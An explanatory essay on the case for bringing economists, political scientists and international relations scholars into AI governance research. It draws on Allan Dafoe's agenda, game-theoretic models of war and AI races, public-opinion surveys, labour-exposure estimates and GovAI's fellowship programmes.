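# Recruiting economists, political scientists and international relations scholars into AI governance research

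## What is the case for recruiting social scientists?

AI governance is the set of norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), as well as the study of them. Researchers in the field might ask whether rival states could check each other's compliance with a treaty on military AI, what a government should do if automation pushes wages down, or who should inspect a company's newest system before release. Economists and political scientists have long asked similar questions about nuclear weapons, trade and factory machinery. So have scholars of international relations (IR), who study how states and other actors compete, bargain and cooperate across borders. The case for recruiting these scholars starts from that resemblance, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made an early version of it.

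Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) distinguishes AI governance from the neighbouring field of AI safety. Safety researchers work on the technical questions of how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions and contexts in which it is built and used. For example, a safety team might find a reliable way to make a system follow its makers' intentions. Governance researchers would study whether a company will spend the extra months to apply it when a competitor is close behind.

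In a 2017 talk, Dafoe relayed a conjecture that getting an AI system to share human values may be fairly easy if developers have time to test the finished system, much as drug companies test a drug, and almost impossible if they don't. If that is right, safety depends heavily on whether developers have the time and incentive to run the tests. Those depend on competition and regulation, which social scientists study. Dafoe said the safety work was for the computer scientists and mathematicians in the audience, but that the work on strategy and policy needed "virtually every skill set".

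### A political scientist changes subject

Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began. Until then he had worked on the causes of peace among liberal states, reputation and honour as motives for war, and methods for more credible causal inference, according to the speaker's biography in *Governing the AI Revolution* (CISAC, 2018), the notice of a talk at Stanford. He explained why he changed subject in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had followed AI since his student days, and used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines couldn't beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, which could. Instead of waiting until he had tenure to take up AI, as he had planned, Dafoe wrote to Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity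 Institute, where researchers were already thinking about very advanced AI.

GovAI dates its founding to Yale in 2016, with Dafoe as founding director. It became an Oxford centre in 2018 and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. (The Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page places the founding at Oxford, presumably counting from the formal centre.) Its early funding was modest. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists two gifts to Yale from the funder Open Philanthropy, totalling $299,320, for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's time in Oxford.

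The man who urged the field to recruit political scientists was a political scientist who had recently joined it himself. He knew first-hand what his discipline had to offer, but he may also have been partial to it.

### What the 2018 agenda contains

The agenda is about transformative AI, by which Dafoe meant advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He described four sources of catastrophe: dictatorships that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, AI systems that don't share human values, and competition so intense that everyone sacrifices what they care about to keep up. Only the third is mainly an engineering problem, and Dafoe thought a race between laboratories or countries would make it much worse.

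He then called all four negative externalities, the economic term for harms that fall on people other than those responsible for them. He wrote that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with such risks. Much of the case for recruiting social scientists depends on that claim, so readers who believe technical alignment is the hard part, however good the institutions, will find the case weaker.

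Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to the work of building a new city. The first is like learning the price and strength of steel. The second is like understanding the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may get in each other's way. The third is like drawing the plan that they would all build if they could agree.

The steel stands for the *technical landscape*: what AI could do, how soon, and how safely. Even here, he named expertise well beyond computer science, including economic modelling, statistics, technology forecasting, the history of technology, ways of eliciting and combining expert judgement, scenario planning, neuroscience and evolution. One task is to estimate the "production function" of AI progress, an economist's term for how output depends on inputs such as computing power, talent, data and time. He wanted a similar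 function for safety. If developers can make AI safe with only a small loss of performance, and a slight lead over rivals brings little extra profit or power, then fairly ordinary institutions may be enough. If safety requires a large loss of performance, governance becomes much harder.

*AI politics* is about the firms, governments, publics and researchers who pursue their own interests in AI. Dafoe listed domestic politics, IR and national security as useful backgrounds, along with methods ranging from mathematical theory and statistics to historical case studies and close contact with the people involved. He also gave six conditions that make international cooperation more likely, and thought AI looked unpromising on four of them: the parties don't share an idea of what counts as compliance, can't easily verify it, stand to lose badly if the other side cheats, and have strong reasons to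 cheat themselves. IR scholars can recognise these problems without knowing anything about neural networks, but they would need to know a lot about them to solve the verification problem.

Dafoe called *ideal governance*, the remaining part of his agenda, the least developed. He asked for scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion to help find out what values a global arrangement should serve. For help with designing the institutions, he turned in section 8 to political science, his own discipline, and political economy. He wrote that how to build institutions that govern a polity is a core problem in both fields. Some of their scholars work mathematically on social choice (roughly, how voting rules and other procedures turn many people's preferences into one decision). Others compare how existing political systems perform, or study the design of constitutions. Dafoe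 argued that, since these scholars already have the expertise, "substantial effort should be spent learning from them and recruiting them", rather than on reinventing good governance. He added that hardly anyone was yet applying these disciplines to AI.

That is the whole recruitment passage, and it is narrower than its reputation might suggest. It concerns recruiting political scientists and political economists to work on the design of institutions. Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe listed economic modelling and IR as helpful but did not call for a recruitment drive. When introducing the same cluster, he also warned that advanced AI could make earlier insights less relevant.

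The phrase "comparative advantage" comes from Dafoe's advice on choosing a research question. He told researchers to favour questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and in which they have a comparative advantage and an interest. A question is more likely to be important if the answer bears on an urgent policy decision, and more likely to be tractable if the researcher can describe a definite strategy for answering it. Neglected questions tend to be those whose answers bring nobody in particular profit or power, and which fall outside what traditional research communities study. He also offered a simpler rule of thumb: begin with whatever grabs you and start "furiously working".

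That advice concerns an individual's comparative advantage when choosing a research question. The idea that social scientists in general have a comparative advantage in AI governance comes from a later reading that combines two passages nearly forty pages apart in the agenda, and Dafoe did not argue for it there. Others have made wider claims. Scholars Strategy Network, for example, describes social science and human rights research as a "critical, and currently missing" foundation for responsible AI governance. Dafoe came closest to such a claim in the podcast, where he told Wiblin and Harris that "we basically need a social science of the AI revolution". But there, too, he recommended that people match themselves to problems individually. He also thought that even people outside the most useful backgrounds could retrain within a year and contribute, which, if true, makes anyone's original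 discipline matter less.

### How comparative advantage works

The later reading might still be correct, so it is worth working out what would have to be true for that. A person has an *absolute advantage* at a task if they are better at it than someone else. They have a *comparative advantage* if they can do it while giving up less other work than someone else would. People often confuse the two, but a person can have one without the other.

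Suppose an office needs memos on a possible AI treaty and evaluations of AI models, which are structured tests of what a system can do. Evaluations are an example of technical AI governance, the part of the field that requires engineering knowledge. In a month, a political scientist can write 4 memos or carry out 1 evaluation, while a very good engineer can do 5 of either. The engineer has the absolute advantage in both tasks, so the political scientist might seem useful only as an extra worker.

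| How they spend the month | Memos | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Both split their time equally | 4.5 | 3 |
| Political scientist writes only memos; engineer spends a tenth of the month on memos | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Under the new division of labour, the office produces as many memos as before and 50% more evaluations. This is because the engineer could complete one evaluation in the time it takes them to write a memo, while the political scientist could complete only a quarter of one. The political scientist should therefore write nearly all the memos, despite being slower at it than the engineer.

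The example assumes that the memos are equally good whoever writes them, and that each person's output rises in proportion to the hours they work, with no loss from switching between tasks. It also assumes that the office wants both products. If nobody reads the memos, the political scientist should work on an evaluation instead, even if they find it difficult. Finally, it assumes that the two coordinate, so that one person's choice changes what the other does.

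That last assumption is easy to overlook. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates it with Carlie, who would produce 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave, who would produce 1 or 4. With unlimited openings, both should do outreach, for a total of 11, and comparative advantage doesn't matter. If each job has room for only one person, Dave should take research, since 1 + 7 beats 2 + 4. But if Dave insists on outreach, Carlie does better in research. 80,000 Hours adds that the value of extra workers may fall only slowly in a large population, so comparative advantage may matter more in a small team than across a large group. Academic disciplines are large groups. It is also hard to judge one's own comparative advantage, according to 80,000 Hours, because it depends on how good everyone else would be at all the available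 jobs.

Even a well-founded claim about the comparative advantage of economists or IR scholars as a group would not show what any one of them should work on. Suppose a second political scientist, who has spent years programming, could produce 2 memos or 4 evaluations in a month. The two political scientists would then average 3 memos or 2.5 evaluations, so an average memo would take them as long as about 0.83 of an evaluation. The engineer's figure is 1, so political scientists would still have a comparative advantage in treaty memos on average. But a memo takes the second political scientist as long as 2 evaluations, so she should be testing models while the engineer does some of the writing.

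### Electricity or superintelligence

Dafoe returned to the subject in a 2020 essay on the opportunities in AI governance and how research there could have an effect. How much social science someone thinks AI governance needs depends on how they picture advanced AI.

Many people had come to the field with a picture of one AI agent, or a handful, far more capable than any human. On that picture the danger sits close to a single event, the creation of such a system, and the obvious investment is in the few groups likely to create it: their safety expertise, their culture, the way they run things. Dafoe set beside this the view of AI as a general purpose technology, such as electricity or the steam engine. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter that shares its main title with the agenda, defined the term as a technology that provides a valuable input to many processes and makes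 important complementary innovations possible. Such technologies change many industries and usually spread gradually. (He also described something in between, a whole ecology of AI systems, some of them like agents and others more like services or corporations.)

If AI resembles electricity, it can cause great harm without anyone acting maliciously or making a mistake. Dafoe's example was the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to name anyone who could have prevented these by behaving better. He called such dangers structural risks, and understanding them requires understanding the structures involved. For instance, better sensors and image analysis might reveal where nuclear-armed submarines hide, but whether that makes war more likely depends on how deterrence and military command work.

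Shifts in power are another example. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength. The declining state would accept if it could believe the promise, but nothing will hold the rising state to its word later, so fighting now may look better than waiting. IR scholars call this a commitment problem, and it can arise whenever a technology quickly changes the balance of power between countries.

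Dafoe saw a greater need to work with social scientists and policymakers because risks of this kind spread over many scenarios, and existing social systems strongly affect how each one turns out. He remarked that most economists and policy analysts already hold something close to the general purpose view. That should make them easier to recruit, although it is also the view that makes their own training look most valuable.

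Dafoe did not think anyone had to choose one picture. A person who worries mainly about superintelligence still has reason to study the economy and politics into which it would arrive. But the weight given to each picture matters. Dafoe noted in the agenda that questions about domestic and mass politics are generally less relevant if AI that matches humans across the board arrives within ten years, a caveat that looks much more pressing in 2026 than in 2018.

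### What the research is for

In the 2020 essay, Dafoe also argued for funding AI governance research. Under what he called the "product model", research is worth funding for its answers, as vaccine research is for the vaccine. He thought this model missed most of the value in AI governance. Under his "field-building model", research also develops people who understand the subject, know one another, and have the standing to help when a head of state or chief executive has to make a decision. Field building means increasing the number, skill, connections and standing of the people who work on a subject. GovAI's fellowships have the same purpose, and the call for its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists political science and economics alongside engineering and computer science.

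Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the research product. For AI safety, he guessed that the product accounts for a larger share, though still less than half.

The 80% is Dafoe's personal judgement. He offered no data or calculation for it, and it's hard to think what data would settle the matter, since one would have to weigh a well-informed adviser at some future summit against a journal article today. It is also the judgement of someone who had founded an organisation that trains people. If the figure is anywhere near right, recruiting an economist can be worthwhile even when her papers change nothing. That also makes the argument for recruitment difficult to refute, because a thin record of publications no longer counts for much against it.

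Dafoe still advised most people to concentrate on producing good research, since that builds their expertise and reputation. He also acknowledged that the product model fits better once a problem is urgent and well defined. Some of the field has probably reached that point. GovAI now reports giving input to US federal policy processes and to AI companies' safety frameworks, where policymakers and companies want usable answers fairly soon.

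Dafoe's main illustration was the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs and sketched their politics in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee a dangerous arms race. But no plan drawn up in 1913 would have been much use in 1945. By then the outcome depended on bargaining between Washington and Moscow over Eastern Europe, espionage, the details of making a bomb, the rules of the new United Nations, and a few personalities. The most serious proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Dafoe credits its existence to the technical brilliance of men like Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer. In his account, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, nearly blocked it, and the financier Bernard Baruch, who took a version of it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for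 it badly.

Dafoe expected the same of AI. He thought a blueprint for international control written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but the people who tried to write one would learn a great deal. They could then adapt what they knew if they had access to those in power when the time came.

This is a persuasive argument for having a broad group of prepared people, but a less direct one for recruiting social scientists, because the two men Dafoe singled out for praise were an engineer and a physicist. He had also told Wiblin and Harris that he largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure, and that the episode was not a clean test of whether binding control can work. The episode can be read as good physics let down by poor diplomacy, which is roughly the problem a political scientist would hope to fix. But if Dafoe is right about Stalin, better advice in Washington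 might have changed very little.

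## Which skills carry over, and what have they produced?

IR theorists' ability to explain how reasonable leaders can fail to reach a deal is probably the clearest example of a skill that carries over to AI. Political scientists have brought the study of institutions and experiments on public opinion, and economists have tried to measure AI's effects on work.

### International relations: why a deal can fail

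Two states that agree on how a war would probably end could, in principle, divide what they are disputing in a similar way and avoid the expense of fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they bluff about their strength or resolve. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets.

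Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. They can share the prizes peacefully, or fight a single war that leaves each side 0.1 worse off and gives the winner everything from then on. The leading state would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but its rival is catching up, so next year that probability will be only 0.4.

If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. To prevent this, the rival could hand over all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. It could also promise a generous share of next year's, but by then it will be the stronger side and will offer just enough to stop the leader from fighting, which is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The leader therefore attacks, because peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to it.

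| Leader's chance of winning next year | Value to leader of war now | Value to leader of the best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | War |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | Peace |

Both sides would do better than in the war under a binding agreement that gave the leader 1.6 and the rival 0.4, since the rival can expect only 0.3 from fighting. But nobody can enforce such an agreement. The only difference in the peaceful case is that power shifts less. The two states' intentions and costs are the same as in the war case.

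The example assumes that the rival can dictate terms next year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a condition that depends less on who makes the offers. A rising state can't credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting. In the example, the rival could expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war next year, so the most it would leave the leader is 0.5, which makes peace worth exactly as much as war. If the leader's chance of winning were going to fall below 0.4, it would fight however the two sides bargained. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the result depends on who has more bargaining power. In general, Powell showed, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting.

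In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion later. A country that leads in AI would therefore not reassure others much by promising never to attack them, because they would also want to know what terms it would demand on trade or disputed territory. Fearon noted that a rising state may do better to give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating gains. Sharing computing power might reassure other countries in the same way.

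*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit to restraint if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. If adversaries are very confident that the country will gain such an advantage and use it against them, a credible commitment looks difficult and may require technical breakthroughs. If they are unsure, more modest measures could be enough to keep them from starting a war.

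### How large is the shift?

IR theory explains why the leader's chance of winning matters, but someone still has to estimate how much AI would change that chance, which is partly a technical question.

Nuclear weapons make the estimate especially important. In one version of Powell's model, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by Δ. If that state is patient and makes the offers, it fights when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war, but if it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. So one of the main questions about AI and preventive war is whether AI could allow a country to fight a nuclear power without suffering nuclear retaliation.

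Fearon considered this thirty years after his original article, in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Fearon argued that a country with AGI could escape retaliation only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or by building an almost perfect defence. To disarm its enemy, the country would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, with no realistic way to test them together beforehand. An enemy facing a perfect missile shield might still smuggle its weapons in.

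He therefore doubted that AGI would shift power enough to justify an intense arms race or a preemptive attack, and worried more about terrorists getting terrible weapons. Even enormous economic growth might not help a country invade a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

Much of this is engineering rather than political science. Fearon relied on Edward Geist's argument, from theoretical computer science, that combining data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable. An IR scholar can see why that claim matters, but needs a computer scientist to check it. Leaders might also act before anyone has checked it. In the same volume, Karl Mueller pointed out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, so fear of a first strike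 could lead to an attack even if that first strike is impossible.

Other scholars have mostly reached similar conclusions about the likelihood of war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assumed that progress towards AGI continues and examined the politics. They judged the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms, but thought a country more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from gaining one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds another reason to doubt that war is likely, which is that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this protection weakens as they start to take it seriously.

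### Six conditions for cooperation

The same reasoning appears in the 2018 agenda, where Dafoe conjectured that international cooperation on transformative AI is more likely when:

1. both sides see a strong interest in reaching an agreement;
2. they already trust each other;
3. they agree on what compliance would consist of;
4. they can verify it easily, publicly and quickly;
5. neither risks much if the other cheats; and
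6. neither has much incentive to cheat.

The commitment problem belongs mainly under condition 5. Dafoe's examples of a low-risk situation include a technology that favours defence, which makes power unlikely to change hands, and a long "breakout time", which is the time a cheat would need to gain a dangerous lead.

He thought AI looked unpromising on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first two, because rivals might come to see racing as a threat to their existence, and because China and the West got on well by the standards of past arms races. The second reason is weaker now. In 2025, Kreps and colleagues' editors described "intensifying U.S.-China strategic competition".

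Dafoe also thought that creative technical work might improve the prospects for verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a 27-author study, starts from the observation that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. IR scholars can say how much certainty a suspicious government would need, and engineers can say whether any inspection method provides it.

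### Political science: what does the public want?

Political scientists often use survey experiments to study opinion. They show a piece of information to randomly chosen respondents, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the choice was random, a systematic difference in answers between the two groups is good evidence that the information changed people's minds.

An early survey on AI governance used randomisation for a simpler purpose, to avoid tiring respondents. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2018. GovAI's researchers, who had registered their analysis plan in advance, wanted views on 13 governance challenges. They gave each respondent five at random, which still provided roughly 770 ratings of each challenge.

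Respondents considered all 13 challenges important, with privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation near the top. Baobao Zhang reported in a 2020 talk, *How social science research can inform AI governance*, that people with degrees in computer science or engineering thought every challenge less important than other people did. Zhang also reported that trust in the organisations developing AI was low to moderate, and particularly low for Facebook. An earlier survey had found similar distrust of Facebook before the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused user data, so the scandal may not be the cause.

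These answers date from before most Americans had used a chatbot, but the desire for oversight seems to have lasted. Caridi-Doyle, of the research organisation RAND, surveyed another 2,000 US adults and found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful AI systems.

More surprisingly, Zhang found in three experimental studies that making workers more aware of automation neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers, a conclusion quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). People often blame immigration and trade for lost jobs, though automation threatens more of them, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). In the talk, Zhang said that many workers underestimate the chance that a machine will take over their job, and that correcting this belief did not make them more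 supportive of redistribution.

This matters to anyone who hopes warnings about AI will build support for a stronger safety net. In a more recent study with similar results, Zhang and Anil Menon gave people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made respondents slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely affected their support for measures such as retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

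This doesn't mean that the public opposes such measures. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI is not yet strongly polarising. They found limited knowledge, widespread pessimism about jobs, and substantial demand for government action. They also recorded whether people signed real petitions on Change.org, a better test of commitment than survey answers. Many people may already want the government to act, in which case another alarming forecast may add little, and campaigners might do better to offer voters a specific policy than to frighten them further.

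Designing and analysing these studies takes disciplinary training but fairly little knowledge of machine learning. A poorly worded question can produce a spurious result, and a researcher who hasn't fixed the analysis in advance can easily find one by accident.

### Political science: designing institutions

Dafoe specifically wanted to recruit political scientists to study institutions. One job is to describe what already exists. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023), written by scholars of political science and law, proposes a research agenda for this. It describes global AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution like the World Trade Organization in trade. Using a Council of Europe inventory, it counts 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015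 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities.

A count like this gives a vague declaration the same weight as a binding law, so Tallberg and colleagues also suggested ways to classify the arrangements. They distinguished rules for AI in general from rules for a single use, such as autonomous weapons, and binding rules from recommendations. Researchers can then ask why states chose one form over another, and whether the process was democratic and the outcome fair. In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues thought most existing work was descriptive or aimed at immediate policy, with little theory behind it.

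A more ambitious task is to design an arrangement that might work, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe try to do in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear programmes need unusual facilities that inspectors can look for, but military AI is often functionally identical to civilian AI, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military and civilian AI easier to tell apart through a "cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military systems to have distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

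The proposal moves the difficulty from inspection to enforcement, since a state that wants to hide a weapon has good reason to leave off the watermark. Whether a watermark can be made hard to remove or omit is also a technical question. The political scientists contributed the observation that inspectors need a visible difference, and they identified who might have an interest in creating one.

Fearon's chapter uses social choice theory to partly answer Dafoe's fear that more capable AI might make this expertise obsolete. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining individual preferences into a collective decision can meet all of a short list of modest requirements, so even a superintelligent adviser could not find one. It also could not discover a single correct way to distribute health care, because people disagree about what is fair. It might still be much better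 than any political scientist at explaining the options.

### Economics: measuring work and weighing risks

Economists can estimate how much work AI could affect by breaking each occupation into tasks and rating whether a large language model (LLM) could help with each one. In the commonly used ratings, a task counts as exposed if an LLM could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. If 40% of a paralegal's tasks and 4% of a driver's were exposed, a firm with 10 paralegals and 30 drivers would have an average exposure of 13%.

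A team including GovAI's Sam Manning did this on a large scale, combining published ratings of occupations with data on how many people firms employ in each. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), LLMs alone expose, on average, 17% of the tasks done by a US company's workforce. That rises to 47% if companies partly integrate the models into the software their employees use.

The gap between the two figures suggests that much of the effect depends on firms redesigning their systems, which takes time and money, as it did with electricity. A government that tracked only how many people were using chatbots could badly underestimate what was coming. Exposed workers might lose their jobs, but they might instead do more in the same hours or spend the time on something else. Exposure ratings also go out of date as AI improves.

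Randomised trials measure what happens when people use the tools. The researcher randomly assigns people to do a task with or without AI, then compares their work. GovAI describes a trial of AI in legal work that tested reasoning models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before answering. Productivity rose by 34–140% on most of the tasks, enough to cut an hour's work to about 25 to 45 minutes. This is stronger evidence than a rating, but it covers a few legal tasks and particular tools, whereas exposure measures cover the whole economy. Such a trial also needs people who know the law well enough to set realistic tasks and judge the answers.

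Economic reasoning is useful beyond the labour market. GovAI researchers estimated that a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre would cost a similar amount in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Lower costs therefore probably don't explain why American firms want to build in the UAE, though the public data were sparse.

Another GovAI researcher, Luca Righetti, estimated what AI companies' tests of biological capabilities imply about terrorism. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti estimated that this would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, and valued the harm at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. Valuing deaths in money is a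 standard technique in economics, and it lets a government compare the danger with the cost of preventing it. Righetti drew his inputs from historical cases, subject experts and forecasters. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar median estimates, but with high uncertainty.

Economists also share game theory with IR scholars. Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply one of its best-known models to AI in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In a simple version, two developers each gain 3 if both test their systems carefully and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each gains 1 more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1 instead of 3. A regulator could change this with any reliable penalty for rushing that is greater than 1. The penalty only works if someone can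 tell who rushed, so verification matters here too.

When the same players meet repeatedly, each may behave well for fear of later retaliation. Fearon pointed out that this doesn't work for two gunslingers, because whoever is shot in the back can't retaliate. How far repeated dealings could restrain an AI race therefore depends on whether the loser can ever catch up, a question economists need engineers to help answer.

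### Writing, and working with other people

Zhang's first recommendation for new social science graduates was to develop strong writing skills. Researchers have to explain their work to academics, policymakers and technology companies, who want different things from it. The other skills they need depend on their speciality. Zhang needed statistics and data science, while colleagues might need game theory, ethnography or the ability to interview powerful people.

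She also encouraged social scientists to work with computer scientists and to study AI in depth rather than take a crash course. Computer scientists benefit too, because AI safety researchers want to run experiments on people and many computer scientists have no training in how to do that. Some of Zhang's colleagues, who knew how to run such experiments, had worked with OpenAI to test whether its GPT-2 model could write news articles that fooled readers.

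Zhang bases her advice on experience rather than a study of who succeeds, but her work shows why she valued writing. While advising the European Commission, her team talked to officials and found that they worried about an AI arms race but did not want to use that phrase. They also cared a great deal about privacy and human rights. The team tried to write recommendations that addressed both concerns in language the officials could use.

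## How have social scientists been brought in, and who has crossed over?

Most social scientists have come into AI governance through a fellowship for newcomers or an invitation from someone already in the field. GovAI has recruited in both ways since it was based at Oxford, so it is the best place to see what came of Dafoe's advice.

### Three months in London

GovAI's main programme for newcomers is the Seasonal Fellowship, three months of full-time work in London or Washington. According to the call for the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, each fellow gets a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. Fellows explore the field for two weeks, then choose a project and spend about ten weeks on it. They can write a journal article, report, op-ed or blog post, depending on whom they want to reach. They also attend weekly seminars, workshops and question sessions with experts,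 and comment on each other's unfinished work.

Ten weeks is short for an economist or political scientist used to spending years on a paper. It is probably not enough time to collect much new data, but it is enough to try a familiar method on an AI question and find out whether the work suits them.

GovAI fellows in London receive £12,000, equivalent to £48,000 a year, plus help with travel. Those in Washington receive $21,000, but GovAI doesn't sponsor visas there.

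Applicants to GovAI first submit a written application. Those who do well take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning, then complete a paid work test from home, and finally have an interview. GovAI looks for good work, relevant expertise, judgement about which research directions are worthwhile and feasible, and "team fit", which includes openness to feedback and comfort in expressing uncertainty. It has no strict degree requirements, and although a doctorate in political science may help applicants do better on the work test, they still have to take it.

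People who already know something about the field can apply for a one-year post instead. GovAI's *Research Scholar* call lists typical London pay of £75,000 to £95,000 and past hires' backgrounds, which include political science, economics, history and law. Scholars have a supervisor and a mentor, and may do research, advise policymakers or start an organisation. GovAI supported 15 scholars in 2025. It has also lent staff to the British government's science and technology department and to the OECD, where they could learn how officials make decisions, which few doctoral programmes teach.

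### From 250 applications to 18,000

The fellowship began in 2019, when GovAI had a core team of seven researchers. GovAI received over 250 applications and accepted five fellows. The next year it accepted seven, around 5% of applicants, and planned to concentrate on doctoral students in Oxford.

By 2025 the programme was far larger. GovAI reports 18,000 applications that year, up from 9,700 in 2024, and 81 fellows, although the director's note in the same annual report gives 74.

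| Year | Applications | Fellows | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over 250 | 5 | under 2% |
| 2020 | about 140 | 7 | about 5% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | about 0.4% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | about 0.5% |

The numbers of applications in 2020 and fellows in 2024 are calculated from percentages that GovAI published. The last two shares are rough because many people apply in one year for a fellowship that starts in the next.

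In 2018 Dafoe thought that hardly anyone was applying political science to AI. GovAI, at least, no longer has trouble attracting interest, as it receives more than 200 applications for each place. The shortage must be of something else, such as supervisors, money or strong candidates. We can't tell which from the totals, because they don't show how many applicants could have done the work or how many were social scientists. Money is less scarce than it was. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about forty times the combined total of the two early gifts to Yale.

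### Which disciplines does GovAI ask for?

GovAI's call for its *Summer Fellowship 2025* listed political science, public policy, computer science, economics, history, sociology, philosophy and law as disciplines of interest. GovAI added that it was "particularly interested in hosting more researchers with strong technical backgrounds". Its *DC Fellowship 2025/26* call listed the same disciplines without this preference, perhaps because the Washington programme is more closely tied to policy.

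For winter 2027, GovAI kept political science, public policy, economics and computer science. It replaced the other four fields with biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management, and added engineering in Washington. It no longer states a preference for technical people, though several of the new fields are at least partly technical.

Most of the fields added to the list are areas of practical expertise rather than traditional university departments. A political scientist who studies China's technology policy now fits under two headings, while a historian or sociologist has to explain why their expertise is relevant. GovAI leaves room for this by saying that relevant expertise is "by no means limited to" its examples. International relations does not appear by name on any of these lists, despite its prominence in GovAI's history.

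The lists show whom GovAI hopes to attract, which may differ from whom it accepts, and its annual report doesn't break fellows down by discipline. For a rough comparison, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a similar fellowship. Of the 28 biographies in its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, five mention training or a profession in economics, political science or international relations. They belong to an economist who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics, two people who have worked on security for the British government, a data scientist, and a second-year undergraduate. None of the five biographies mentions a doctorate. Eight other fellows have studied computer science or engineering.

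Short biographies omit details, and the count depends on whom one includes. It excludes Robert Greer, for example, a professor who studies public administration and public finance. Still, most of the five seem to have studied social science before pursuing another career. Dafoe had wanted the field to recruit scholars who could bring their discipline's accumulated knowledge.

### Jobs outside research

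Some of the unmet demand is for people who don't do research. GovAI says the field urgently needs operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who can work with policymakers. It therefore created an Applied Track, first offered in summer 2026.

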